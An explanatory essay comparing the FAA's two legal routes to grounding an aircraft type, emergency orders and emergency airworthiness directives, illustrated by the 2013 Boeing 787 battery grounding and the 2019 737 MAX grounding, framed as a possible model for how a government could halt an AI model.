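# Grounding Aircraft by Emergency Order or by Emergency Airworthiness Directive, and What Each Offers for Halting an AI Model

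## The two legal routes to an immediate grounding

A grounding is an official ban on flying a particular type of aircraft, usually imposed after an accident and lifted once engineers have found and fixed the cause. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation safety, decides whether to ground a type and can do so within hours. It can issue either an emergency airworthiness directive, which is a safety rule attached to a product, or an emergency order, which is a command to people about what they may do. The FAA used a directive to ground the Boeing 787 in 2013 and an order to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. A government that wanted to halt an artificial intelligence model quickly would face a similar choice between a rule about the model and a command to whoever runs it.

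An *operator* is whoever puts an aircraft to use, whether an airline or a private owner. The FAA approves the design of an aircraft model by issuing a *type certificate*, and the approved design (drawings, materials, operating limits) is the *type design*. All aircraft of one type design share its flaws, so if one cracks or catches fire, the others may have the same problem. *Airworthiness directives* exist for that situation. Under part 39 of the FAA's regulations (eCFR, *Airworthiness Directives*), they are legally enforceable rules that apply to aircraft, engines, propellers and appliances (the instruments and equipment on board). Most directives let aircraft keep flying but require an inspection or a new part by some deadline, and the FAA issues them after the public has had a chance to comment on a proposal. The FAA issues emergency directives without first publishing a proposal.

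### Section 46105(c), clause by clause

The FAA's power to issue an emergency order comes from two sentences of federal law, subsection (c) of 49 U.S.C. § 46105, *Regulations and orders*. Subsections (a) and (b) set the ordinary rules. Under (a), an FAA regulation or order takes effect within a reasonable time and remains in effect under its own terms or until another replaces it. Under (b), an order must include the findings of fact it is based on, and the agency must serve it on the people it affects. Subsection (c) is the exception for emergencies. Only the FAA Administrator can use it, although (a) and (b) also cover the Secretary of Transportation and the head of the Transportation Security Administration.

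The Administrator can issue an emergency order when "of the opinion that an emergency exists related to safety in air commerce" and that emergency requires immediate action. The section does not define "emergency", and it does not require an accident, a defect or a finding about any product. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the order that grounded the 737 MAX, paraphrases the statute as applying when the Administrator "determines" that an emergency exists, which sounds firmer than Congress's word, "opinion".

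An "emergency" under section 46105(c) can be a condition of the whole aviation system, as an FAA order from November 2025 shows. Government funding had lapsed, air traffic controllers had worked without pay since October 3, and the FAA worried about fatigue and staff shortages. The FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) required airlines to cut their daytime domestic schedules at 40 busy airports, by 4 percent on November 7 and by 10 percent a week later. It also confined commercial space launches to the hours between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The agency based the order on voluntary safety reports, growing delays and other signs of strain in its data. It could not have used an airworthiness directive, because it had found no fault with any aircraft. Section 46105(c) was not the order's only legal basis, since the agency also relied on its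 powers over airspace and its general power to issue orders.

A power that depends on one official's view of an emergency could be challenged as too vague to be lawful, but a federal appeals court upheld a similar power in 1975. After an Air East airplane crashed in January 1974, killing twelve people, the company challenged the FAA's emergency revocation of its air taxi certificate, its license to carry passengers. According to the case note *Certificates-Emergency Revocation*, the court held that the FAA could revoke such a certificate without notice or a prior hearing when it determined that an emergency existed, and that the statute was neither unconstitutionally vague nor a violation of due process. That statute concerned certificates, so the ruling supports section 46105(c) only by analogy.

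Once the trigger is met, the Administrator may act "on the initiative of the Administrator or on complaint", so the agency doesn't need a request from outside. Because the verb is "may", nobody can force the agency to act under this clause.

The Administrator may "prescribe regulations and issue orders immediately to meet the emergency". A regulation usually sets a standard for a whole class of people or things, while an order usually settles a particular matter. An order can be very narrow, as in the Third Circuit's *Ickes v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2002), where one man challenged an emergency cease-and-desist order about himself and his aircraft. The 737 MAX order was nearly as broad as a regulation, because it covered everyone who operated the type in US territory.

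An airworthiness directive is a regulation, and section 46105(c) covers "regulations." On a plain reading, the Administrator could therefore issue a grounding directive under that section and skip most of the procedure that directives normally go through. In practice, the FAA issues directives under another section of the Code, and its own procedural rules commit it to following ordinary rulemaking law when it does.

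The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule, invite and consider comments, publish the final rule, and then wait at least 30 days before it takes effect. Section 46105(c) removes all of these requirements. It lets the Administrator act "with or without notice". The Administrator may also act "without regard to this part" or to the subchapter of title 5 that contains the Act's procedural requirements. "Notice" most naturally means advance warning that the agency is about to decide something. It would be odd to read the phrase as permission for a secret order, because people can't obey an order they haven't heard of.

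"This part" means part A of subtitle VII of title 49, which contains most of the law on air commerce and safety, including section 46105 itself. Read literally, the phrase would free the Administrator from the duty to state findings of fact and even from the section on judicial review. The FAA has not acted on that reading. Its 737 MAX order set out numbered findings and explained how an affected person could petition a court of appeals. The history of the clause, discussed next, also supports a narrower reading.

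Under the last sentence of the subsection, the Administrator "shall begin a proceeding immediately" about the emergency and give it preference when practicable. The agency seems meant to act first and do the work it skipped afterwards. But Congress did not specify what kind of proceeding this should be, when it must finish, or when the emergency order lapses. In the 737 MAX order, the agency wrote that it "intends to initiate a proceeding, as appropriate", which is much weaker than the statute's wording. The flight-cut order of November 2025 had a public docket, but in the order the FAA announced no further proceeding and committed only to monitoring the data and changing the order as needed.

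An emergency order therefore lasts until the FAA ends it with another order. The flight cuts ended this way. An amendment was in place and the remaining cut was 3 percent when the Department of Transportation's *Cancellation of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* removed that cut and the other restrictions.

### What the rewording of 1994 left out

Congress first wrote this power into section 1005(a) of the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 (*Public Law 85-726*). That version is wordier than the current one. When Congress reorganized its transportation laws into title 49 of the U.S. Code in 1994, the drafters cut phrases they thought unnecessary and explained each cut in notes.

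| Wording of 1958 | Present wording | Drafters' reason |
|---|---|---|
| "either upon complaint or his own initiative without complaint" | "on the initiative of the Administrator or on complaint" | "without complaint" is surplus |
| "at once, if he so orders" | "immediately" | "if he so orders" is surplus |
| "without answer or other form of pleading", and with or without a hearing or report | "without regard to this part and subchapter II of chapter 5 of title 5" | removes unnecessary words |
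| "such just and reasonable orders, rules, or regulations" | "regulations" and "orders" | "just and reasonable" is surplus |
| "as may be essential in the interest of safety in air commerce" | no equivalent | surplus |
| preference "over all others under this Act" | preference "when practicable" | "over all others" is surplus |

Most of these changes are tidying, but the loss of "just and reasonable" and "essential" seems substantive. Under the 1958 wording, an airline could have argued that an emergency order was unreasonable, or that safety did not require it. The current wording leaves out the terms that supported those arguments, and someone who read only the current Code would think the power was broader than the one Congress created.

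The reorganization probably did not remove those limits. The law that carried it out, the U.S. Congress's *H. R. 1758* (1994), restated the older laws "without substantive change", and its section 6 forbids reading the new text as making one. If the dropped words were surplus, the limits they expressed must already have been part of the power and should still be part of it. The same argument narrows the puzzling release from "this part". In 1958 Congress had excused the Administrator from pleadings, hearings and reports, which are all procedural, but not from the rest of the aviation statute.

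The FAA has used this kind of argument in its own favor. In the November 2025 order, it described its power over airspace, which comes from a different section of the 1958 Act, in the old wording, including "as he may deem". It explained in a footnote that the 1994 drafters had omitted those words as surplus and had not meant to change the law. Since the FAA has read back into a statute omitted words that enlarge its discretion, it is in a weak position to object when an airline reads "just and reasonable" back into section 46105(c).

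### The emergency directive, step by step

The directive's authority comes from 49 U.S.C. 44701, under which the FAA promotes safe flight by prescribing regulations, and from part 39, which sets out how directives work. The FAA's *AC 39-9*, a guidance circular, traces section 44701 to Title VI of the same 1958 Act. Both routes to a grounding therefore come from that Act, the emergency order from its provisions on orders and procedure and the directive from its provisions on aircraft safety.

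The directive also starts lower in the agency. An emergency order depends on the Administrator's opinion, while the FAA has delegated the power to issue directives to managers in the Aircraft Certification Service, its engineering arm. Under *Airworthiness Directives*, an internal FAA order of May 2025, the Chief Counsel's office must approve each directive for form and legality. The draft of the newest revision of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual* allows only a division director or that director's deputy to sign. It also bars staff from releasing a "sensitive" directive, a category that includes any directive grounding aircraft, until the head of the service has approved an alert to the Administrator.

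Before issuing a directive, the FAA must find an *unsafe condition* in the product. It must also find that other products of the same type design probably have the condition or will develop it. Part 39 does not define "unsafe" any further, so the first finding depends on engineering judgment. Because of the second requirement, directives address designs rather than individual machines. If a mechanic has damaged one airplane and there is no reason to expect the same damage elsewhere, the manual directs staff to use another remedy. The FAA does not need to know the cause of the unsafe condition. It issued emergency directive 2025-23-53 on November 14, 2025, while investigators were still trying to determine why an engine and its pylon had torn away from a Boeing MD-11 during takeoff.

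The FAA usually responds to an unsafe condition by proposing a rule and taking comments. An unsafe condition alone does not justify emergency treatment. According to the draft manual, staff use an emergency directive when the condition presents an immediate risk to safety of flight, owners or operators must act immediately, and the agency cannot wait even for publication in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal of rules and notices. If there is time to publish but not to take comments, the FAA issues what it calls an immediately adopted rule.

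Because the directive is still a regulation under the Administrative Procedure Act, the FAA must find *good cause* to skip the comment period, meaning that prior notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency makes a second such finding to put the rule into effect in less than 30 days. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), the published version of directive 2025-23-53, explains in a few lines that the condition was so severe that no affected airplane should fly before an inspection, and that waiting for comments would have left them flying.

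Good cause also limits what an emergency directive can contain. In its draft manual, the FAA tells staff to test each required action separately for good cause. A ban on flight until inspection may pass easily, but a permanent modification that will take two years to install leaves time for comments and has to go through the ordinary process. The manual uses the term "bootstrapping" for using the urgent action to justify including the modification in the same emergency directive. This is one reason the FAA so often labels emergency directives interim action, as it did with 2025-23-53.

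The agency must then distribute the directive. Within 24 hours of receiving the signed text, staff post it online and send it to foreign aviation authorities. For large airplanes, they email the affected operators and mail copies to the owners in the FAA's aircraft registry. The FAA's *N 8900.386*, a notice to its inspectors, records the agency's move from fax to email for airlines. Airlines confirm receipt by replying, which matters both legally and practically.

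An emergency directive binds by *actual notice*. Ordinary rules bind everyone once they appear in the *Federal Register*, because the public is then presumed to know about them, even if no one has read them. An emergency directive has not appeared there yet, so it binds only those who have personally received it, from the moment they receive it. The FAA's public page *Emergency Airworthiness Directives* describes sending copies to all known owners and operators of affected US-registered aircraft by fax, letter or other methods. Under the stricter draft manual, people who do not receive the text in person or by US mail need not comply, even if they have heard about it, which is hard to reconcile with the manual's own instruction to email the airlines. The requirement for personal receipt hardly matters for a fleet held by a few large carriers, but it could matter for a small airplane that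 has changed hands twice since anyone updated the registry.

Publication extends the directive to everyone who did not receive it directly. The FAA is supposed to publish it within 30 days, and the text should match the emergency version except for typographical corrections and standard additions such as cost estimates. Otherwise early recipients and everyone else would be under different rules for the same defect. Owners and operators who received Directive 2025-23-53, for example, had to stop flying on receipt, on or soon after November 14. The FAA published it in the *Federal Register* on November 24, and it took effect for everyone else on December 1. The public could comment until January 8, 2026, about two months after the grounding, and the FAA undertook to consider the comments and perhaps amend the rule.

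From then on, an operator breaks the law with each flight of an aircraft that does not meet the directive. Under part 39, the directive applies even if someone has altered or repaired the aircraft in the area at issue. There are two formal ways to fly without following the directive as written. Anyone may propose an *alternative method of compliance*, which is another way to address the unsafe condition, or a different deadline, and may use it if the responsible FAA manager agrees that it provides an acceptable level of safety. An operator may also obtain a *special flight permit* for a limited flight, such as a trip to a repair base. Part 39 makes these permits available unless a directive rules them out, and the FAA can refuse one if the aircraft cannot make the trip safely. For the MD-11 and related aircraft, the FAA reversed this default and allowed no such flights without specific approval.

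Only operators of US-registered aircraft have to comply with a directive. The FAA sends copies to other countries' authorities to inform them, and they decide for themselves whether to act. To withdraw a directive, the FAA has to change the regulations again, normally after publishing a proposal and taking comments. An operator seldom has to wait for that, because an aircraft that has met the requirements can fly while the directive remains in force.

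Either route can ground every aircraft of a type while leaving its type certificate in force. Suspending the certificate temporarily withdraws the FAA's approval of the design, and the FAA does this under a separate power, now in 49 U.S.C. 44709 and formerly in section 609 of the 1958 Act. An action against a certificate can also take effect immediately in an emergency, but in *Nevada Airlines, Inc. v. Bond* (1980), a case about an airline's certificate, the Ninth Circuit treated the need for immediate action as a separate question from the merits of the revocation.

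## The Boeing 787 grounding of 2013 by emergency directive

On January 16, 2013, the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 by sending its operators an emergency directive that required them to fix the airplane's batteries before the next flight, although no fix existed. The 787 was Boeing's newest long-haul airliner. It had been in service for about fifteen months, and airlines had about 50 of them. Each carried two identical lithium-ion batteries. The main battery powers the airplane on the ground while the engines are off and supplies backup power in flight. The other starts the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small engine that generates extra electricity. Lithium-ion cells hold a lot of energy for their weight, but they contain a flammable liquid, and a cell that overheats can keep getting hotter on its own. The FAA's existing battery rules did not cover these risks, so in 2007 it had set nine *special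 conditions*, which are extra safety requirements for a novel feature of a particular design.

On January 7, about fifteen minutes after a Japan Airlines 787 parked at its gate in Boston, maintenance and cleaning workers saw smoke coming from an electronics bay. The passengers and crew had already left. Firefighters put out a fire in the auxiliary power unit battery, and one of them suffered minor injuries, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit group. Four days later the FAA announced a review of the 787's critical systems but let the airplane keep flying. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood said he wouldn't hesitate to fly on one (Polek, 2013, *Feds’ Announcement of 787 Review Fraught with Ambiguity*).

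The second failure happened in flight on the morning of January 16 in Japan (still January 15 in Washington). The crew of an All Nippon Airways 787 on a domestic flight noticed an odor and got a battery warning. They diverted to Takamatsu, saw smoke after landing and ordered an evacuation. Four of the 137 people aboard suffered minor injuries during the evacuation. Investigators found that the main battery had overheated. All Nippon and Japan Airlines, which together flew about half of the world's 787s, then stopped flying the type without waiting for a regulator. The FAA announced its directive later the same day, less than 24 hours after the landing, according to NYCAviation's *FAA Orders Airlines To Stop Flying Boeing 787* (2013).

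### A ban written as a repair instruction

Directive 2013-02-51 required operators to "modify the battery system, or take other actions" before further flight, using a method approved by the manager of the FAA's Seattle Aircraft Certification Office. It applied to every Model 787-8, the only version airlines had at the time, and took effect on receipt. The quotation comes from the directive's original text, which a member of a pilots' forum pasted into the thread *B787 Fire On Ground at BOS*.

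The directive grounded US-registered 787s without using the words "ground" or "prohibit." It set a condition that operators had to meet "before further flight," and they could meet it only with an approved method. On January 16 the Seattle manager had approved no method, and Boeing had none ready to submit, so any ordinary flight by a US-registered 787 would have broken the law. Three months later, the FAA wrote that the directive had "effectively grounded" the fleet because no design solution was available.

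The phrase "or take other actions" gave some flexibility to the FAA but none to operators, since any other action needed the same manager's approval. If engineers had decided that frequent inspections were enough, or that the airplane should carry a different kind of battery, the manager could have approved that without anyone rewriting the rule. Oddly, the next paragraph of the directive contains the usual offer of an alternative method of compliance, so the Seattle manager could approve an alternative to a method that he or she had not yet approved.

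The directive has no end date and sets no test that a repair must pass. It also does not restrict special flight permits, so an operator could still ask for one. In its press statement that day, the FAA said that operators "must demonstrate" that the batteries were safe, which is closer to a standard than anything in the directive. The directive does not recommend that other countries' regulators ground the aircraft too, although Boeing (2013) described it as doing so.

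Six of the 787s in service, about one in eight, were on the US register, and all six were United's. Foreign airlines or governments grounded the rest. By 11 that night, LOT of Poland and LAN of Chile had grounded their airplanes, India's regulator had told Air India to do the same, and Japan's regulator had said it would order the grounding that the country's two 787 operators had already begun.

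The FAA published the directive in the *Federal Register* on February 22, 37 days after sending it out, and it took effect that day for everyone who had not already received it. The delay made little practical difference, because the only US operator had known about the directive from the first day. Directives normally estimate the cost of compliance, but the FAA wrote in this one that it had no definitive data. It invited comments until April 8, although nobody could yet describe the requirement.

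### Finding an unsafe condition without knowing the cause

The FAA stated in the directive that the cause of the two failures was under investigation, but it also determined that the unsafe condition was likely to exist or develop in other airplanes of the same type design. It could make that determination because engineers can often judge a hazard, and how likely it is to recur, before anyone knows what caused the first failure.

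Before the 787 entered service, engineers estimated from testing that the chance of a battery *venting* (building up enough pressure to burst a safety plate on a cell) was one in 10 million flight hours. When the grounding began, the whole fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours and had already had two smoke events. At the predicted rate, the expected number of ventings in 52,000 hours is 52,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or about 0.005. If failures are independent, the chance of two or more is roughly half the square of that figure, or about 1 in 74,000. The observed rate was one per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the prediction. Two events are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but they are enough to show that the original estimate was wrong or that something had changed since engineers made it. Either possibility applied to every 787 because they all had the same batteries.

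The FAA's head of aviation safety gave Congress a similar explanation that June. In *The Certification of the Boeing 787 Aircraft and the Lessons Learned*, Gilligan (2013) listed three reasons for the decision: the agency had little operating experience with the airplane, the two failures came close together, and one of them happened in flight. She said that with an older type, the agency can weigh a failure against hundreds of thousands of flight hours. It had no such record for the 787, and the grounding gave the agency more time.

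Gilligan also told a House subcommittee that the system had worked. She said the failure over Japan stayed within the battery, the rest of the airplane performed as designed, and the crew landed safely. Her account seems inconsistent with the finding that the design was unsafe, partly because she described what had happened, while the finding concerned what a further failure could do. The directive cites possible damage to critical systems and the potential for fire in the electrical compartment. But her account was also too generous. By April the FAA was citing an interim report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents, that described a failure to contain electrolyte, heat and smoke within the Boston battery's case.

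### The repair and the second directive

The NTSB traced the Boston fire to short circuits in one cell of the APU battery, which made the other cells overheat. The temperature inside the case passed 500°F. Investigators still did not know what had caused the short circuits when the 787 went back into service.

Boeing and the FAA designed a repair that did not depend on knowing what had caused the short circuit. Boeing's engineers and outside battery experts listed the possible causes of a short circuit inside the battery, narrowed them to four or five, and addressed all of those. On March 12 the FAA approved Boeing's plan for testing the redesign, and on April 19 it approved the redesign itself. On April 26 it published directive 2013-08-12, which replaced the January directive and took effect the same day (FAA, 2013).

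The new directive names the work. Before further flight, operators must fit new batteries, new chargers, an enclosure around each battery and ducts leading out of the airplane. The FAA described three layers of protection:

- To make the failure of one cell less likely, each cell gets an electrically insulating wrapper and locking nuts on its terminals. The case drains better, and the charging system works over a narrower range of voltage.
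- To stop a failure from spreading, there is more insulation between the cells, heat-resistant sleeving on the wiring, and vents in the case to let gas out.
- To protect the airplane if the whole battery fails anyway, the case sits inside a sealed stainless steel enclosure. Pressure bursts a metal disc, and a titanium duct carries the heat and gas overboard.

The FAA could let the airplane fly with the cause still unknown because of the third layer, the enclosure. If it works, it matters much less why a battery has failed. Gilligan pointed to precedents. Investigators never learned what made the spark that blew up the center fuel tank of TWA Flight 800, so the FAA's remedy was to fill such tanks with gas that will not burn. After two fatal accidents involving the rudder of the Boeing 737 in the 1990s, the agency changed the design, the procedures and the training without being sure of the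 root cause.

The second directive let each airplane fly again once its own installation was complete. It kept the phrase "before further flight", but operators could now meet the condition. State Aviation Journal reported the FAA's assurance that no modified 787 would return to service until the agency had accepted the work. DW's *FAA clears Dreamliner fix* (2013) reported the end of the ban on April 25, a day before publication. The grounding lasted 100 days, from the emergency directive to the effective date of its replacement.

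Under the wording of the January directive, the FAA may not have needed a second rule. The Seattle manager could have approved Boeing's redesign as the "method", and United could have installed it and resumed flying. But replacing the directive made this particular repair compulsory, put it on the public record, and excluded future airplanes from the rule, since they would leave the factory with the new batteries.

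The FAA skipped prior public comment on both directives, for nearly opposite reasons. Its good cause in January was the risk to passengers if the airplanes kept flying, while in April it was the economic burden on airlines if the airplanes stayed grounded during a comment period. The 787 sequence comes close to the "bootstrapping" of a permanent modification that the FAA's draft manual now warns against, even though the agency used two directives instead of one. But it is hard to see what else the agency should have done, because the first directive named no repair and each week of comments on one would have prolonged the ban. The repair's cost was modest by industry standards. The FAA estimated about $465,000 per airplane and $2.8 million for United's six, some of which the warranty might cover.

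### Was it a misuse of the directive?

Early in 2013, the aviation news publisher AIN ran a "Torqued" column attacking the FAA's choice of instrument. AIN's archived copy has no byline, but John Goglia, an aircraft mechanic who sat on the NTSB from 1995 to 2004, almost certainly wrote it. He signed a later "Torqued" column, *FAA Must Get Its Act Together on ADs* (2013), and in the 787 column the writer mentions having walked through the wreckage of many accidents.

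Goglia agreed with the grounding and praised the FAA for acting before anyone had died, though he suspected that the Japanese airlines had forced the decision. (The timing is consistent with this, but the emergency landing would explain the decision just as well.) However, he objected to the use of a directive that set out no inspection or corrective action. He asked what it could mean to require modification by an approved method "when no method is provided", and said the FAA had made a sham of the process.

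Goglia's later column helps explain why this bothered him so much. In it he defends two mechanics whose certificates the FAA had revoked for allegedly failing to follow an Airbus directive. According to Goglia, the instructions required them to look for cracks around rivets in a place that had no rivets. A mistake in a directive can end a mechanic's career. To a mechanic, a directive is a list of work to perform and sign for, so one that lists no work must seem absurd.

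Goglia also argued that the FAA should have directed its order at Boeing, because United could not fix a fault in the airplane's design. He thought the proper way to do that was to suspend the 787's type certificate, as the agency had done with the DC-10 in 1979, and he inferred that the FAA had contorted the directive to spare Boeing the embarrassment of a suspension. He also worried about how the grounding would end, because it is easier to say that an operator has complied with a directive than to establish that an airplane meets the requirements of its type certificate.

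The complaint about the missing repair is legally weak. Part 39 allows directives to impose conditions and limitations as well as inspections and repairs, and a ban on flying until the FAA approves a fix is a condition. Neither of the two findings the FAA must make requires it to have a remedy ready. If one did, the agency couldn't use a directive against a fault it didn't know how to repair, and such faults are usually the more frightening ones. The FAA imposed the same kind of condition on the MD-11 in 2025.

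Despite the directive's wording, the FAA was open about the grounding. In its press statement on the first day, it said that operators had to "temporarily cease operations", and Gilligan later told Congress that "we decided to ground the fleet". If this was a disguised ban, only its legal form was disguised. Goglia presented his suspicion about the motive as a deduction from the odd wording.

Airlines can't redesign a battery, but they also can't design the repairs for most other design faults that directives address. The manufacturer works out the repair and the operator has it installed. The legal duty falls on the operator because the operator decides whether the airplane takes off. The 787 directive didn't order Boeing to find a repair, and it turned out not to need to. The FAA later wrote that the directive had also prevented deliveries of new 787s, and Boeing put more than 200,000 engineering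 hours into the problem. A manufacturer with no airplanes left to sell would have had less reason to hurry. But suspending the type certificate wouldn't have compelled it to design a new battery either, so both instruments have this gap.

Goglia worried that the grounding would end softly, but it did not. DOM Magazine's *FAA Approves Boeing 787 Certification Plan* reproduced the FAA's March 12 announcement, which required Boeing to show that the redesign met the applicable safety regulations and the special conditions, as a new battery would have to under the type certificate. The agency also watched more closely than it had the first time. In the hearing record, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Lessons Learned from the Boeing 787 Incidents* (2013), Gilligan explained that people authorized to act for the FAA had found that Boeing met the special conditions for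 the original battery. For the redesign, FAA employees themselves witnessed most of about 20 tests. She estimated the agency's effort at 7,000 hours, but cautioned that this included managers' time, which the FAA does not always count in an ordinary certification. She attributed the closer attention to the finding of an unsafe condition, which she said "always drives a higher level of FAA involvement".

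While the redesign was still under discussion, the aviation analyst Aboulafia (2013) complained in *February 2013 Letter* that Boeing was offering a quick fix instead of a permanent one, though he allowed that it might well work. His complaint was about Boeing's engineering culture, and it would have applied equally if the FAA had suspended the certificate.

The FAA chose to be this strict, though the directive did not require it. "A method approved by the Manager" could have covered a thorough redesign or a superficial one, and the text gave United, Boeing and the public no standard for telling them apart. The FAA could have answered much of Goglia's criticism by adding a clause that required any approved method to meet the special conditions it had set for the battery in 2007.

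## The Boeing 737 MAX grounding of 2019 by emergency order

The FAA also issued an emergency directive for the Boeing 737 MAX, but it did so four months before the grounding and let the fleet keep flying. The MAX is the newest generation of Boeing's narrow-body 737. The FAA approved it in March 2017 by amending the type certificate it had issued for the original 737 fifty years earlier. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board.

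### The directive of November 2018

Suspicion soon fell on flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines are bigger than the previous 737's and sit higher and farther forward. In a few situations, such as when the airplane nears a stall, they make the control column feel lighter than FAA regulations allow. Boeing added MCAS to restore the heavier feel. When a sensor showed a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

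The FAA (2020) explained how this went wrong in a review it released the day it lifted the ban. MCAS took its reading from one sensor at a time, so a single bad sensor could set it off. A pilot could override it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Each push moved the stabilizer up to 2.5 degrees from its current position. After several pushes, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the column alone.

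Indonesian investigators shared their first analysis of the Lion Air flight data with the FAA on November 4. The agency assessed the risk the next day, warned foreign authorities on November 6 and issued emergency directive 2018-23-51 on November 7. The directive, which the FAA called an interim action, required operators to revise the MAX's flight manual. Under the revision, pilots had to follow the checklist for a runaway stabilizer if the stabilizer moved without a command and any of nine listed signs appeared, such as a shaking control column or airspeed readings that disagreed. That checklist uses two cutout switches, which shut down the stabilizer's motor and thereby disable MCAS.

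The FAA had already found an unsafe condition in the MAX, but it thought pilots could manage it. Its main evidence was the Lion Air airplane's previous flight, when the same fault occurred and the crew worked through the checklist, used the switches and landed at their destination. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior warning could do the same. But only two crews were known to have faced the fault, and one of them had crashed, so this was weak evidence about an average crew.

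The directive also left out any mention of MCAS or the Lion Air crash, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* of September 2020. Boeing had kept MCAS out of the crew manual, and many pilots had never heard of it. At a meeting with Boeing on November 27, 2018, an angry official of the Allied Pilots Association, a pilots' union, said that the Lion Air crew hadn't known the system was on the airplane. A Boeing official at the meeting expected to have a software fix in about six weeks.

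The committee found that Boeing also had a test result that should have reduced confidence in pilots as the backup. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed a response in four seconds. Boeing told the committee it could find no record of having shared the result with the FAA.

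In early December 2018 the FAA estimated that, even with the directive in force, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths if Boeing never fixed MCAS. The estimate covered the whole life of the fleet, which the agency put at 4,800 airplanes over 30 years, and assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The committee called the decision to keep flying a gamble with the public's safety.

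The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, however, and the same assumptions give a much smaller expected number of crashes over so short a period. If all 4,800 airplanes flew for the full 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 airplane-years. The world fleet had reached 387 by March 2019, according to the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019). From December through July, a fleet that size would fly about 258 airplane-years, with about 0.03 expected crashes. This rough calculation probably understates the rate, since Boeing would deliver the 4,800 airplanes over many years.

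The share of pilots who would fail matters far more. If it were ten in 100 instead of one, the expected number of crashes before the fix would rise to about 0.27, or roughly a one in four chance of another crash. The FAA had little basis for choosing between those figures. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the agency lacked measured data on how pilots react to abnormal situations, HSToday reported.

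Boeing sent the FAA its plan for new MCAS software on January 21, 2019. In February Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told two members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one off" and blamed poor performance by the pilots.

### March 10 to March 13, 2019

On March 10 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. That day the FAA had only partial data on the flight, from ground receivers that had picked up some of the plane's radio broadcasts of its altitude and speed.

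On March 11 the FAA sent foreign authorities a notice listing what it had done about the MAX since the first crash: the November directive, its oversight of Boeing's new software, and updates to training and manuals. The notice contained no new restriction. The agency received fuller satellite tracking data the same day, and its staff worked on it through March 12 and into the early hours of March 13.

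Acting Administrator Daniel Elwell later told Congress why the FAA had left the airplane flying during those days (*Status of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2019). The agency had reviewed safety data from US operators and found no systemic problem, and no foreign authority had given it data that warranted action. The first reason is weak because only 74 MAXs were on the US register. A fleet that small could easily fly for months without the kind of sensor failure that set off MCAS, so its clean record was little evidence of what would happen when a sensor did fail.

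On March 13, wreckage from the crash site showed that the airplane had been in a configuration that would have armed MCAS, which operates only when the pilots are flying by hand with the wing flaps up. The FAA also compared the refined satellite track with data from the Lion Air flight recorder and saw a possible link between the two crashes. It issued the emergency order that day, without waiting for data from the Ethiopian airplane's recorders. The FAA was the last major regulator to ground the MAX, according to The Independent's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023).

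### Two readings of the wait

In April 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, published a report on how the agency had assessed the risk after each crash. Individual engineers in the Seattle office that oversaw Boeing had recommended grounding the MAX during the investigation because the two accidents looked similar to them. On March 12 one engineer drafted an analysis that estimated the risk at more than 13 times the agency's guideline, according to a Reuters article, *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. An FAA official said the draft suggested a 25 percent chance of an accident within 60 days if nobody changed the airplanes. The draft lacked detailed flight data, so it was never completed or sent to managers for review.

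Journalists read these findings in opposite ways. The Independent ran an Associated Press story saying that top officials "overruled" the engineers. Wallace's *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation* gave a similar account for CNN. Mark Phelps disputed such reports in AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. He quoted the inspector general's finding that officials had wanted better data before deciding, and that their emails from March 10 to 13 supported this. The first raw data had been too coarse to compare with what investigators knew about the Lion Air flight, and some early information about the Ethiopian airplane's configuration had suggested that MCAS might not be involved.

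Some engineers recommended a grounding and their managers decided against one, so it is fair to say the engineers were "overruled." But the word is misleading if it suggests that headquarters rejected a finished analysis, or that everyone in the Seattle office disagreed with headquarters, since managers in Seattle also chose to wait.

The inspector general found that the wait fitted the FAA's "typical processes" but, as Wallace reported, called those processes "outdated". The FAA had not revised the underlying order and guidance in over a decade, and its engineers did not all get the same training. The inspector general made seven recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. The first was that the agency document how it makes key safety decisions, including decisions to ground a fleet.

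The draft analysis allows a rough estimate of the risk of waiting. If the risk was the same every day, a 25 percent chance over 60 days is about 0.5 percent a day, or 1.4 percent over three days. The risk was probably falling, because foreign regulators were grounding much of the world fleet. Sawt Beirut, which carried the Reuters article, quoted the inspector general's finding that FAA officials "expressed frustration" with those regulators for acting before they had data linking the crashes. By the draft's numbers, a delay of a day or two therefore carried a small risk. But the officials did not know that the evidence would arrive on March 13, and each further day of waiting would have carried the same risk.

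Section 46105(c) did not require the FAA to wait. The Administrator need only be of the opinion that an emergency exists and needs immediate action, and two similar crashes of a new type within five months could have supported that opinion on March 10. The FAA was applying a stricter test, in keeping with what Elwell called "data-driven decision making". It had moved faster with the 787, grounding it within a day of the second battery failure, though nobody had died. In the FAA's defense, the 787 failures involved two batteries of the same design, and the smoke was visible. With the MAX, the FAA at first knew only that two airplanes of the same type had crashed soon after takeoff.

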